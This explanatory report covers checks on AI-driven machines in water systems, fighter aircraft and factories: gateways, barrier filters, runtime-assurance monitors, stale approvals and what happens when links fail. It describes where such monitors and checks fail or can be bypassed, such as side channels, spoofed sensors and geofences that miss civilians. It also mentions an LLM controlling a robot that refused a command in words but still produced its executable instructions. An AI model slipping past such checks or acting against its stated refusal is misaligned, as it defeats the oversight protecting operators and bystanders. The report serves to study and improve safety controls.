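# Checking the actions of AI-driven machines in disconnected and contested environments: industrial control, robotics and defence

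## What a check on each action is, and what changes when no one can be reached

AI systems now advise or operate machines that pump water, cool buildings, fly and fire weapons. Engineers call most of the civilian equipment operational technology (OT), meaning the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. Action-level control is one way to keep an AI system from doing damage through these machines. It checks an action before it takes effect, and permits, alters or blocks it. This differs from training, which tries to shape all of a model's behaviour in advance, and from auditing, which comes afterwards. Many checks depend on a person or computer somewhere else, which is a weakness because the machines are often in places where the network is slow, absent or under attack.

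In an invented but fairly ordinary case, a water company runs an unstaffed pumping station forty kilometres from its control room. A computer at the station runs a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, set up as an agent that can call software tools as well as write text. The agent reads pressure and flow and proposes changes, and company policy requires an operator to approve every valve opening. One night the radio link drops. A few minutes later the pressure reading for the main starts to climb, and the agent proposes opening a bypass valve into a lower section of pipe. Opening the valve saves the main from bursting if the reading is right, but causes an accident if the sensor has failed or a repair crew is working in the lower section. The operator would know about the crew but can't be reached.

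### From sensor to valve

In its 2023 guide to OT security, NIST, the US standards institute, describes the control loop as the basic unit of such systems. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a response, and an actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) changes the process. At the pumping station, the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed, repeated cycle. The agent works one level above the PLC and changes targets or requests single actions.

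Opening the bypass takes five stages. Sensors report the pressure. The agent uses the report to propose a command, such as "open the bypass to 40%". A check compares the proposal with a rule or with somebody's judgement. If the proposal passes, the system releases the command to the PLC. The PLC drives the valve motor, and water moves. Before the release, a refusal only delays the action, though delay can be harmful, as the pressure in the main shows. After the release, the only remedy is another action, which has to go through the same stages while the first is already having its effect.

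An enforcement point is a component that an action must pass through and that can block it. Designers sometimes try to put it in the model itself, by training or instructing the model to decline dangerous requests. This is weak because nothing separate then checks the proposed action before it reaches the machine. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a model refused a command in words but still produced the executable instructions for it.

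A gateway, meaning software between the agent and the control network, does better. *TwinGridShield* (2026) sets one up for an agent that helps to run an electricity grid. The agent holds no credentials for any actuator and can only submit actions of fixed types. Before the control interface receives an action, a monitor uses a simulation of the grid to predict the state that would follow. The guarantee holds only if the monitor, the estimate of the grid's present state, the grid model, the list of limits and the access rules are all correct.

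The controls also have to be on the path that an action takes. *guardscope* (2026), a framework for measuring what such controls cover in software agents, lists 15 paths that an agent's action can take and eight designs for placing the control, and derives which paths each design can check. Physical sites also have alternative paths. According to NIST, remote stations often have a connection for diagnostics and repairs, usually over a separate modem or network line. A gateway on the main link would not check a command sent over a separate line.

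The check can also sit in the local controller, where it keeps working when the link is down. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which a language model adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast, certified controller runs the process in milliseconds and a safety filter vets what the model sends down. One such filter, the control barrier function, shows what it means to alter an action rather than block it. Let *h* be the margin to a limit, here the maximum pressure minus the current pressure. In its simplest form the filter accepts a command if

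*dh/dt* ≥ −α*h*

which lets the margin shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. If a command would break the condition, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it. With a limit of 10 bar, a current pressure of 8 bar and α = 0.5 per second (invented figures), the pressure may rise by at most 1 bar per second. At 9.5 bar it may rise by at most 0.25.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), the last barrier likewise runs at the frequency of the control loop. When it stops an action, it also reports back to the planning software, which can then look for an alternative. In one example, rearranged furniture blocks a robot's delivery point, and the barrier sends the planner an updated obstacle map. Aviation has a similar design called runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor and fallback take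 over from a complex controller before it does harm.

Finally, the check can sit in the actuator or beside it. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure and needs no computer. Refineries and chemical plants often have a safety instrumented system, a separate control system whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when the plant passes certain limits. A safe state is the condition engineers put a machine in when it must not continue: stopped, shut down or, for an aircraft, flying level. NIST notes that these systems are often independent of the ordinary controls, with their own sensors, logic and valves, so that a failure of the ordinary controls does not disable them.

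Moving the check closer to the actuator makes it faster and harder to bypass, but gives it less information. A relief valve responds only to pressure, while a gateway can use the proposal, the predicted consequences and perhaps the maintenance schedule. *guardscope* reports the same trade-off inside computers, where monitoring at the level of the operating system's core captures nearly every action but none of the content. At the pumping station, the decision depends on whether a crew is in the lower section, and that information is in the control room, so losing the link removes both the operator's authority and the operator's information.

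### Why filtering words or reading logs falls short

The filters that chatbot makers use to catch harmful text work poorly for machines, because the harm is usually not in the text. As Huang and colleagues point out, "move forward" is a safe command in open space but a catastrophic one near a cliff or a person. Likewise, the words "open the bypass valve" don't show whether opening it is dangerous. The monitor in *TwinGridShield* therefore ignores the wording behind a proposal and checks only its predicted physical effect.

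Judging actions one at a time also has a limit, because ten valve movements that are harmless individually can together empty a reservoir. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that successfully blocking single unsafe actions does not make the whole task safe, and that no current system reliably solves this problem at scale. Part of the solution is a check that keeps track of what the agent has already done. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes one that determines whether an action is allowed now based on which permissions the agent has already used up. Ordinary access control usually lets an agent use the same permission repeatedly.

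Reviewing logs afterwards works tolerably well for a lot of office software, since an administrator can restore a deleted file or reverse a payment. Physical effects, such as a flooded cellar, often can't be undone. Although a review of the logs comes too late to prevent the effect, it can still help establish what went wrong and who allowed it, and *TwinGridShield* chains its records cryptographically for that purpose.

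### Fixed rules and AI checkers

"AI-driven enforcement" can mean checks on machines that AI drives, or checks that AI models carry out. The pumping station needs checks on its AI-driven machines, but whether AI models should carry them out is a separate question.

A fixed rule compares numbers or categories and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. It is also quick. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports an overhead of milliseconds per rule for one such method. But a fixed rule only covers situations that someone foresaw. For example, a rule that forbids opening the bypass above a certain downstream pressure would not protect a repair crew in an empty pipe, because the pressure there is below the limit.

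An AI checker is an AI model that judges whether another system's action may go ahead. It can weigh things nobody wrote a rule for, such as a maintenance note that mentions a crew. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes several examples. AutoRT, a robot system, screens actions against a written "constitution" before they run but does not monitor them during execution. GuardAgent is something of a hybrid because it writes checking code as needed. It reached over 98% accuracy on tests of access control in healthcare.

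That figure may be high enough for many office uses. The pumping station's tasks are so different that there is no particular reason to expect the same figure there. But if it did carry over, and the agent proposed one action a minute, an error rate of 2% would mean about 29 wrong judgements a day. Some would be needless refusals, and most of the rest would probably do no damage, but nobody would accept a relief valve with that error rate. A sensible design uses the fixed rule to enforce physical limits and lets the AI checker refuse actions the rule allows, but not permit any the rule forbids.

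### Late, missing and unattended answers

A remote machine can lose human oversight in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. People often say that oversight was lost without saying how.

Latency means the answer comes too late. Distance adds to it, as does the time a person or an AI takes to think. One reason NIST gives for automatic control is that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably. Language models have the same problem. In Du and Chan's analysis, a model's thinking time acts like a communication delay, because the measurements behind its answer are old by the time the answer takes effect.

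When a link is lost, communication between the machine and its operator has failed, and no answer comes. *Large Language Models in the Loop* treats a failed call to the model as a lost packet, after which the previous setting stays in force. This simplifies the mathematics but could be dangerous on site, because a setting that suited the pressure at midnight still applies at 3 a.m., when the pressure may have changed. One alternative is a lease, a permission that lapses after a set time unless somebody renews it. In a contested environment, where an adversary jams, deceives or attacks the machine, its sensors or its links, the adversary may also choose when the link is lost.

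*Disconnected but resilient* (Meyer and Larmanjat, 2026), written for Google Cloud, recommends that an agent which normally uses a large model in the cloud should switch to a smaller one on the device when the connection fails. The agent can then keep proposing actions, but the switch does not restore contact with whoever was approving them. If the AI checker also ran in the cloud, the site is left with a weaker model proposing actions and no checker. The paper also recommends fixed interlocks between the model and its tools, which force a fallback to a safe state when an action leaves the permitted range. The interlocks do more for safety than the smaller model does, but they also have to be on the device.

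At first, a slow link and a dead one look the same from the station, because no answer has arrived in either case. Somebody has to choose how long the machine waits before it treats the link as lost, and that is a safety decision even if it appears in the software as an ordinary timeout setting.

Inattention is a separate problem, in which the link works and a person could answer in time, but nobody is looking. A faster connection would not help. Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025) gives an example involving human intruders rather than an AI system. Hackers took control of a dam at Bremanger in western Norway and opened a flood gate, releasing 500 litres of water a second (about 7,200 cubic metres in total) for four hours before anyone detected and stopped the attack. No one was injured.

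How much an operator's inattention matters depends on their role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so nothing happens if the operator is absent. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, but every action goes ahead if they are absent. The distinction comes up most often for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a person is watching.

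### The time budget

Whether a check can help against a developing hazard comes down to a sum:

sensing + link + decision + actuation < time until harm

Suppose that the main at the pumping station bursts 2 seconds after the pressure begins to climb. All the figures here are illustrative.

| Step | Remote operator | Local check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Link, there and back | 0.6 s | none |
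| Decision | 2.0 s | 0.02 s |
| Actuation | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Total | 3.0 s | 0.42 s |

The operator's answer takes effect one second after the burst, while the local check finishes 1.58 seconds before it. A faster link would not make the operator's answer arrive in time, since the total is 2.4 seconds even with no transmission delay. A remote computer that decided in 0.02 seconds would act in time over the same link, taking 1.02 seconds in total, as long as the link held.

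Sensing and actuation would leave an AI checker at the station at most 1.6 seconds for its judgement. A checker that needed 1.2 seconds would have time for only one. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* notes that a language model receives a refusal as an error message and may propose something else, which requires another call to the model. A second judgement would bring the total to 2.8 seconds even if the new proposal took no time. The table also leaves out the time the agent needed for its first proposal. Du and Chan put language models on a timescale of seconds to minutes, so a relief valve should handle a 2-second hazard rather than the agent.

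Real delays can be much longer than these. In NIST's example of a supervised network, the control centre polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds, although alarms can interrupt. Waiting for the next poll may use up the whole time budget before the operator sees the reading. Designers therefore have to plan for the slowest plausible case rather than the average one.

In these terms, latency makes the sum too large, a lost link makes the link term infinite, and inattention does the same to the decision term, which was four hours at Bremanger. But the budget matters only when waiting does harm. If the agent proposes to refill a tank before morning, the check can take an hour. The danger then is that the approval goes stale, meaning it was right when the operator gave it but is wrong by the time the action takes effect.

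### When the check cannot finish

When no answer arrives in time, a check that fails closed refuses the action, and one that fails open allows it. (Engineers also use these terms for a valve's position, which can cause confusion.) Failing closed is usually the cautious choice in office software, but with physical processes either choice can be dangerous, as two accidents that didn't involve AI show.

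Refusing by default was dangerous at Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (National Research Council, 2014) describes a control circuit on the unit's isolation condenser, a cooling system, that could shut four valves if a pipe broke. The circuit was designed to respond to a loss of power as if a pipe had broken. When the tsunami cut its power, it signalled all four valves to close, and the reactor lost essentially all its cooling. How far the valves inside the containment closed is still uncertain, because it depended on the order in which three power supplies failed. Without working instruments, the operators took about 3 hours to understand fully that the condenser was not working, and the on-site emergency centre took until nearly midnight.

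Next door, the operators of Unit 2 had started a different cooling system just before they lost power. Its valves were designed to stay in position if power failed, so they stayed open, and the system ran for almost three days with nobody able to monitor or control it. Luck had a good deal to do with that, but the same flood hit both units, and leaving the valves as they were gave the operators far more time than a design based on the worst case. The worst-case design was a reasonable precaution against a broken pipe, but it was wrong for a plant without electricity.

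In the gas pipeline accident at San Bruno, California, in September 2010, by contrast, a regulating valve opened when it lost its signal. Electrical work at a terminal about 39 miles from the site had disturbed a power supply. The preliminary report of the NTSB (2010), the US accident investigation board, states that the valve moved from partly to fully open "as designed". That default keeps gas flowing to customers, but it also raised the pressure to 386 pounds per square inch, where a second valve, driven by air pressure and needing no electronic input, held it. (A later account by the CPUC, California's utilities regulator, gives at least 396.) The pipe ruptured, and eight people died.

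The open valve triggered the failure but was only part of the cause. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) identifies the probable cause as a badly welded section of pipe from 1956, which gave way when the pressure rose, and the company's failure to find and replace it. The air-driven valve worked, but it was set to a higher pressure than the flawed weld could bear, and a check at the actuator can only enforce the limit that somebody chose for it.

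The valves opened at 5:22 p.m. and the pipe ruptured at about 6:11. The NTSB found that workers at the terminal did not realise the valves had opened until a remote operator told them three minutes later. For about 46 minutes before the rupture, the workers and the operator both knew and could talk to each other. After the rupture, the company took 95 minutes to stop the gas, largely because mechanics had to drive out and close valves by hand. That delay falls under the actuation term of the time budget, and no improvement to the check would have shortened it.

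So a single default for a whole machine is probably a mistake. The designer of the pumping station could make the check fail closed for starting a pump, if the town can manage on its tanks until the link returns, and let the bypass open on pressure alone. But the local controller would have no information about a repair crew working in the pipe. The old solution is for the crew to padlock the bypass valve shut before anyone climbs in, and to accept that the main may burst.

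## Aircraft that take over from the pilot: Auto GCAS and the X-62A

The F-16 fighter has a local check that still works when nobody can respond. In May 2016, a student pilot flying one over Arizona passed out because of a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the turn became a dive and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Warnings sounded in the cockpit, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times to order the student to recover. At about the third call, the aircraft rolled upright and pulled out of the dive by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

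The instructor knew what was wrong and the radio worked, but the only person who could move the controls was unconscious, which made the decision term in the time budget infinite. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the student, runs on the aircraft's own computers and works without contact with anyone. It follows fixed rules and isn't an AI system, but US test pilots now let AI fly similar jets within automatic limits based on the same idea.

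### How the recovery works

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out the design, which the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA tested together. The system repeats the first four of these steps throughout the flight:

1. The computer reads the aircraft's position and motion from its existing navigation equipment.
2. It scans a stored digital map of the terrain ahead, divides the terrain into bands by distance, and keeps only the highest point in each band. This gives a side view of the worst ground the aircraft could meet.
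3. It predicts the path of a recovery. The prediction starts with a short delay in which the aircraft carries on as before. Then come a roll to wings level, a pull at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and a climb. The calculation takes in the aircraft's mass, what it is carrying and the thrust available.
4. It adds an allowance for errors in the map, the navigation and the autopilot, and compares the path with the terrain.
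5. If the recovery would clear the ground, the computer does nothing. At the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile, as the U.S. Air Force describes it, the recovery starts.
6. After a last check of its own data, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and hands the aircraft back to the pilot.

In the third step, Auto GCAS checks whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground, which remains possible until very late. A system that activated whenever the aircraft was heading for the ground would do so constantly, because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose.

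Skoog lists three design priorities for Auto GCAS, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Doing no harm means moving the aircraft only when there is reasonable certainty that this won't make things worse. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the Air Force's own magazine, adds that the system must not cause a loss of control or exceed what the aircraft or the pilot can withstand. Not impeding the pilot matters because pilots would soon stop trusting a system that pulled them off their targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first pilot Auto GCAS saved was in a steep strafing attack, where a split second separated a normal dive from a fatal one.

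This order of priorities also means that the system should leave the pilot in control when the data look wrong. In the terms used for valves and gateways, it fails open. That default is reasonable when a pilot is aboard and probably awake, but engineers who moved the same software to an aircraft without a pilot would have to reconsider it.

Skoog's team measured safety by available reaction time, which is how many more seconds the system could have waited and still missed the ground. Early test runs kept this margin at four seconds or more. The team then planned to reduce it to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds on selected runs, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. Shapiro reports that by the end of testing in 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure.

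According to Shapiro, the system was fully working in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of a study of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force doctor and pilot, found that the study had counted accidents without adjusting for hours flown. The adjusted data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

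AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count: 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. The page is undated but mentions a move to the F-35 in 2019, so the count is from that year or later. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated manufacturer's page, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The saves are better evidence than that projection. In the 2016 case, for example, the instructor worked out what had happened from the cockpit recording.

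### When the fallback has to take over

Hobbs and colleagues use the 2016 rescue to introduce runtime assurance in general. In that case, the complex controller was the pilot. Nobody can prove in advance what a pilot will do, so the design requires only that a simple, verified fallback can recover the aircraft from wherever the pilot has taken it. The same argument applies if a neural network is flying.

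The paper defines the constraint set as all the states in which the machine is within its limits, and the safe set as the smaller group of states from which it can stay within them from then on. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't in the safe set because it can't stop in time.

In the Simplex architecture, the complex controller has full control while the machine stays within the set of states from which the fallback controller can recover. Just before the machine would leave that set, a monitor switches control to the fallback, regardless of the complex controller's commands.

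For a simple machine, engineers can calculate the safe set in advance. An F-16 has so many combinations of speed, attitude, load and terrain that calculating the boundary of the set would be very hard. Auto GCAS instead repeatedly simulates the recovery from the aircraft's present state. As long as the simulated recovery clears the ground, the aircraft is inside the set.

This is attractive for AI because engineers don't have to verify the monitor and fallback again each time they change the controller. Commercial aviation requires very strong evidence about any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Flight tests alone could hardly provide that for a neural network, especially one that its developers keep retraining. But Hobbs and colleagues do not present runtime assurance as a substitute for having some confidence in the controller. A good monitor would overrule a bad controller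 much of the time, so the system would be safe but not very useful.

### Altering a command

A Simplex switch replaces the controller's command altogether, whereas the control barrier function from the pumping station example only adjusts it. In general form, the filter chooses the command *u* that makes

‖*u* − *u*₀‖

as small as possible while keeping

*dh/dt* ≥ −α*h*

Here *u*₀ is the command the complex controller requests, *u* is the command the filter sends to the actuators, and the double bars measure the difference between them. As before, *h* is the margin to the limit, now calculated by any suitable safety function of the machine's state, and *dh/dt* is its rate of change under *u*. Engineers choose the positive constant α (in s⁻¹) to set how quickly the machine may use up its margin.

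If *h* starts at a positive value *h*₀, after *t* seconds it is at least *h*₀e^(−α*t*), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

The filter then works only if *h* is chosen well. Take a vehicle at distance *d* from a wall, travelling at speed *v*, with brakes that can slow it by at most *a*. Setting *h* = *d* captures the requirement that the distance stay positive, but it leaves out the distance the vehicle needs to stop. With α = 2 per second, the filter would let the vehicle travel at 10 m/s until it was only 5 m from the wall, although with brakes of 5 m/s² it needs 10 m to stop. The filter would then require more braking than the vehicle can deliver.

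A better choice subtracts the braking distance:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

Full braking now always satisfies the condition, so the filter never has to ask for the impossible. Working out *dh/dt* for this function gives a limit on acceleration:

*dv/dt* ≤ *a*(α*h*/*v* − 1)

The table applies it to a vehicle doing 10 m/s at various distances, with braking of 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second (illustrative figures).

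| Distance to wall | Margin *h* | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | speeding up by at most 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | holding speed, but not speeding up |
| 20 m | 10 m | braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m | 0 m | full braking only |

If the controller is already braking hard enough, the filter does not change its command. A Simplex monitor with the same brakes would intervene only at 10 m, by braking fully. Both prevent the collision. The filter brakes more gently but intervenes from further away, which might suit a bus with standing passengers. Auto GCAS intervenes late and hard because its designers ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions.

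### What a second of delay costs

So far the brakes have responded at once. In practice, the sensors, the check and the brakes all take time. If the total delay is τ seconds, the vehicle keeps its speed for that long before it starts to slow, and the distance it needs is

*v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 10 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², a vehicle needs 1 + 10 = 11 m to stop if the delay is 0.1 seconds, and 10 + 10 = 20 m if it is 1 second. The extra 9 m come entirely from the longer delay. Designers have to subtract *v*τ from *h* as well, or the filter will treat the vehicle as safe when it is already too late to stop. Auto GCAS allows for this by including a short delay at the start of its predicted recovery.

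A machine can also compensate for a slow check by moving more slowly. To stop within 11 m despite a one-second delay, the vehicle would have to slow from 10 m/s to about 6.6 m/s. That may be tolerable for a warehouse robot with an AI checker, but an aircraft that slows too much stalls. This is a practical reason for the division of labour Du and Chan describe, in which a language model may choose targets but a fast local controller does the stopping.

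### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, uses to test control software. In December 2022, developers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded AI agents that had flown simulated dogfights and let them fly the real aircraft (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). The agents directly controlled how it rolled, pitched and turned.

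By September 2023 the X-62A was flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the tests began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart. Nobody on the ground could have approved individual manoeuvres at that range.

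The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. They could hardly have verified a neural network again every night, but they could leave the layer that protected the aircraft unchanged.

The Air Current describes this layer, which the school calls "safety trips" and first proved in the late 1990s. The system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. This is close to Simplex, with a person as the last stage. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still look bad before they improve.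 But he said every AI test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

The safety pilots could also disengage the AI themselves. Kohler, writing for the Air Force, reports that they never had to use the switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it leaves out the automatic trips. The number of those would better indicate how well the AI kept within the limits, but neither Kohler nor The Air Current gives it. Even that number would not show whether the AI made sensible decisions within the limits, which the trips were not designed to check.

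### From flying to sensing

The AI has had more to do in more recent tests. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced a series of tests in which its own AI directly controlled the X-62A for the first time, in a missile-evasion scenario (The Aviationist, 2026). In April 2026, the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, using an infrared sensor to follow a real T-38 jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) notes that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data.

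Live sensors introduce a kind of error that the safety trips were not built to catch. If an agent mistakes one aircraft for another and smoothly intercepts the wrong one, the jet may stay well within its flight limits throughout.

A parallel programme in April went beyond protecting the aircraft. It put a third-party AI agent on board and tested enhanced safety rules that stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by their users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Kohler doesn't say what the limits were or how often the rules took effect. According to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), the aircraft's upgrade will continue with more computing power, data links and a new radar, which its maker, RTX, announced in December 2025.

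The method has also spread beyond a single unusual aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA plans to move on to several aircraft at once and to combat beyond visual range, where its programme manager says many hard questions about trust in the AI remain.

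All these aircraft had a pilot in the cockpit. When the X-62A's safety trips disengage the AI, the pilot can take over without relying on a radio link. An uncrewed aircraft would need another automatic controller to take over, one that could fly it home or at least bring it down where it would do no harm.

### What the method needs

Runtime assurance needs a trusted model of the machine and its surroundings, and the Auto GCAS engineers had an exceptionally good one. Skoog counts 22 years of development on one experimental F-16, with over 2,500 automatic recoveries, and engineers still planned later tests to collect data where the simulation was poor. The terrain that the aircraft must avoid also stays fixed. A robot lifting a box of unknown weight, or a car among pedestrians, is much harder to model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real machine departs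 significantly from the model. Designers can allow for a wider range of behaviour, but this shrinks the safe set, so the fallback takes over more often.

Auto GCAS also needs trusted sensors. It uses the aircraft's existing ones, including GPS, which keeps it inexpensive but means it lacks the independence of a safety instrumented system with its own sensors. An enemy who fed the aircraft a false position could, in principle, make it compare a sound prediction with the wrong part of the terrain map. The system's integrity checks guard against faulty data, but data designed to look right are harder to catch. The terrain map also doesn't show other aircraft, for which the Air Force developed a separate system.

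Finally, there has to be a known safe manoeuvre. For a fighter close to the ground, that is nearly always pulling up. A loaded transport aircraft can't pull 5 g, and in a narrow valley it may have to turn as well as climb. Two good fallbacks can also conflict, since a climb that avoids a ridge may lead into another aircraft. Shapiro mentions an Air Force effort to combine the ground and air collision-avoidance systems. In war, climbing out of a valley may expose the aircraft to missiles. The pumping station's bypass valve has a milder version of the same problem.

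### Can "do not hit a civilian" be a formula?

Auto GCAS's rule, "Do not hit the ground", is unusually easy to enforce. It can be written as a safety function equal to the aircraft's predicted height minus the height of the terrain and an allowance for error, all of which the aircraft can calculate.

The rule "do not hit a civilian" can be written in the same form, with *h* as the distance from the aim point to the nearest civilian, minus the weapon's lethal radius. But that distance is hard to find, because no instrument measures whether a person is a civilian. An AI model would have to infer this from images, and the right answer may depend on what the person is doing and why. The filter would then precisely enforce a safe distance from the people the model identified as civilians, but it would not make that identification any more reliable.

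An operator can easily specify some of a mission's limits, such as its area, time window, top speed, minimum height and places to avoid. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) cites work that uses control barrier functions to keep fixed-wing aircraft and racing drones inside geofences, which are boundaries drawn on a map. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* includes such limits in its design. Before the machine observes anything, a check on the operator's instructions derives caps on speed, force and proximity, along with places, times and tasks that are off limits. The lower layers receive these as constraints. But the paper describes automatically turning informal intentions into checkable rules as an open problem.

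The reply is correct but incomplete. Limits of this kind restrict where and when a mistake can happen, and an attack drone could keep enforcing them after losing its link. But they are substitutes for what people care about, and they can stop matching it. Suppose an officer draws a box at noon around a road that only military vehicles have been using, and permits a drone to attack vehicles inside it until one o'clock. At twenty past twelve, a bus full of villagers turns onto the road. The drone is inside its area, within its hours and above its minimum height, so attacking the bus would pass every check.

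## Factory robots: slow AI checkers and approvals that go out of date

In a factory, a permission can go out of date in about a second. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assembly station where a planner built on a language model decides to restart a conveyor and pick up the next part. The model needs about a second to decide, and the proposal may then wait for an operator's confirmation. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command that reaches the controller is correctly written and was right when the planner chose it, but it would now start the belt while somebody may be reaching into it.

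D'Agati and colleagues call this the execution gap. They wanted to find out which component should make the last check before a command runs, and whose record of the plant that check should use. They don't claim to have invented the idea of rechecking a command at that point. In their system an AI model may propose the action, but fixed rules check it.

### From decision to effect

Their model separates four moments. The planner first decides on a command using what it has read about the line. At validation, a checking program compares the command's assumptions with the plant's current records. At release, a gateway passes the command to the software that carries it to the controller. The effect is the conveyor starting to move. The plant can change between any two of these moments.

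Each command includes its assumptions and a time limit. For the restart command, the assumptions are that the line is in run mode (the conveyor has only paused while the station waits) and that the robot's gripper is open.

The checking program reads a copy of the line's state, which can be out of date. A pause takes effect first in the station's PLC, which then updates a shared database over the network. Suppose, for illustration, that an update takes 5 milliseconds to reach the database and a command takes 10 milliseconds to get from the check to the conveyor. The check then uses the line's state from 5 milliseconds earlier, and the belt starts 10 milliseconds later. If the line is paused at any point in those 15 milliseconds, the check misses it.

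The authors call this the unprotected interval. Faster equipment shortens it, but a check on a copy can't reduce it to zero because messages take time to travel. Asking the PLC directly for the line's state doesn't solve the problem either, because the answer may be out of date by the time it arrives.

### Where to put the last check

The simplest remedy is for the gateway to read the database again just before it releases the command. This catches an operator's pause that reached the database while the language model was running, but not one that is still on its way there.

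With an atomic commit, the database checks the assumptions and records its authorisation in one indivisible step. Every database update then falls clearly before or after the authorisation, so an auditor can see from the log if a pause arrived just after the commit. But the command still has to travel to the conveyor, so the commit doesn't shorten the unprotected interval.

An interlock moves the check into the PLC, which confirms that the line is in run mode and starts the belt within a single cycle. The PLC doesn't wait for a message between the check and the start, so a pause can't occur between them.

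The interlock still doesn't catch a pause that ends before the command arrives. If the operator has already resumed the line, the PLC finds it in run mode and starts the conveyor. That may be fine, but the operator may not have expected an old command to arrive, or a part may be in a different place after the pause. The factory should decide whether to allow the restart, but an interlock that checks only the present state can't enforce a rule against it.

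A version-conditional command can guard against changes in the line's state after the check, even if the line has since returned to its earlier state. The PLC keeps a counter and raises it by one whenever the state changes. If the counter was at 41 at the time of the check, the command means "restart the conveyor if the counter is still at 41". A pause raises it to 42 and a resume to 43, so the PLC refuses the command even though the line is running again. Databases and web servers use the same method to stop one user from overwriting another's changes. The command includes the expected number, so the planner never has to communicate with the PLC.

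The table shows what each check does about a pause. The entries for the PLC apply only to information that the PLC itself owns.

| Last check | Pause before the check | Pause between check and effect | Pause undone before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh check of the database | blocks the command | misses it | misses it |
| Fresh check with a counter | blocks the command | misses it | blocks the command |
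| Atomic commit with a counter | blocks the command | misses it, but the log shows it | blocks the command |
| Interlock in the PLC | blocks the command | no gap | misses it |
| Version-conditional command | blocks the command | no gap | blocks the command |

A command that depends on data held by several systems remains a problem. If the restart also requires the right product order, and a separate factory computer holds that order, the PLC has only a copy. The version-conditional command then protects against a pause but not against a last-moment change to the product order.

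### What escaped in the tests

D'Agati and colleagues tested these remedies on several set-ups. Some ran entirely on one server, with artificial network delays. Others linked separate computers over Wi-Fi or a long-distance connection, and two ran on small boards with ARM and RISC-V processors. The team also used OpenPLC, free software that does the job of a PLC. Every controller was software and no actual conveyor moved, even in the "physical" cells, which used real computers and networks.

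In the main experiment, the researchers submitted a restart command and paused the line up to 200 milliseconds later. With a fresh check of the database, 567 of 1,100 commands took effect on a paused line, compared with 569 with an atomic commit. On OpenPLC, about one in six commands did.

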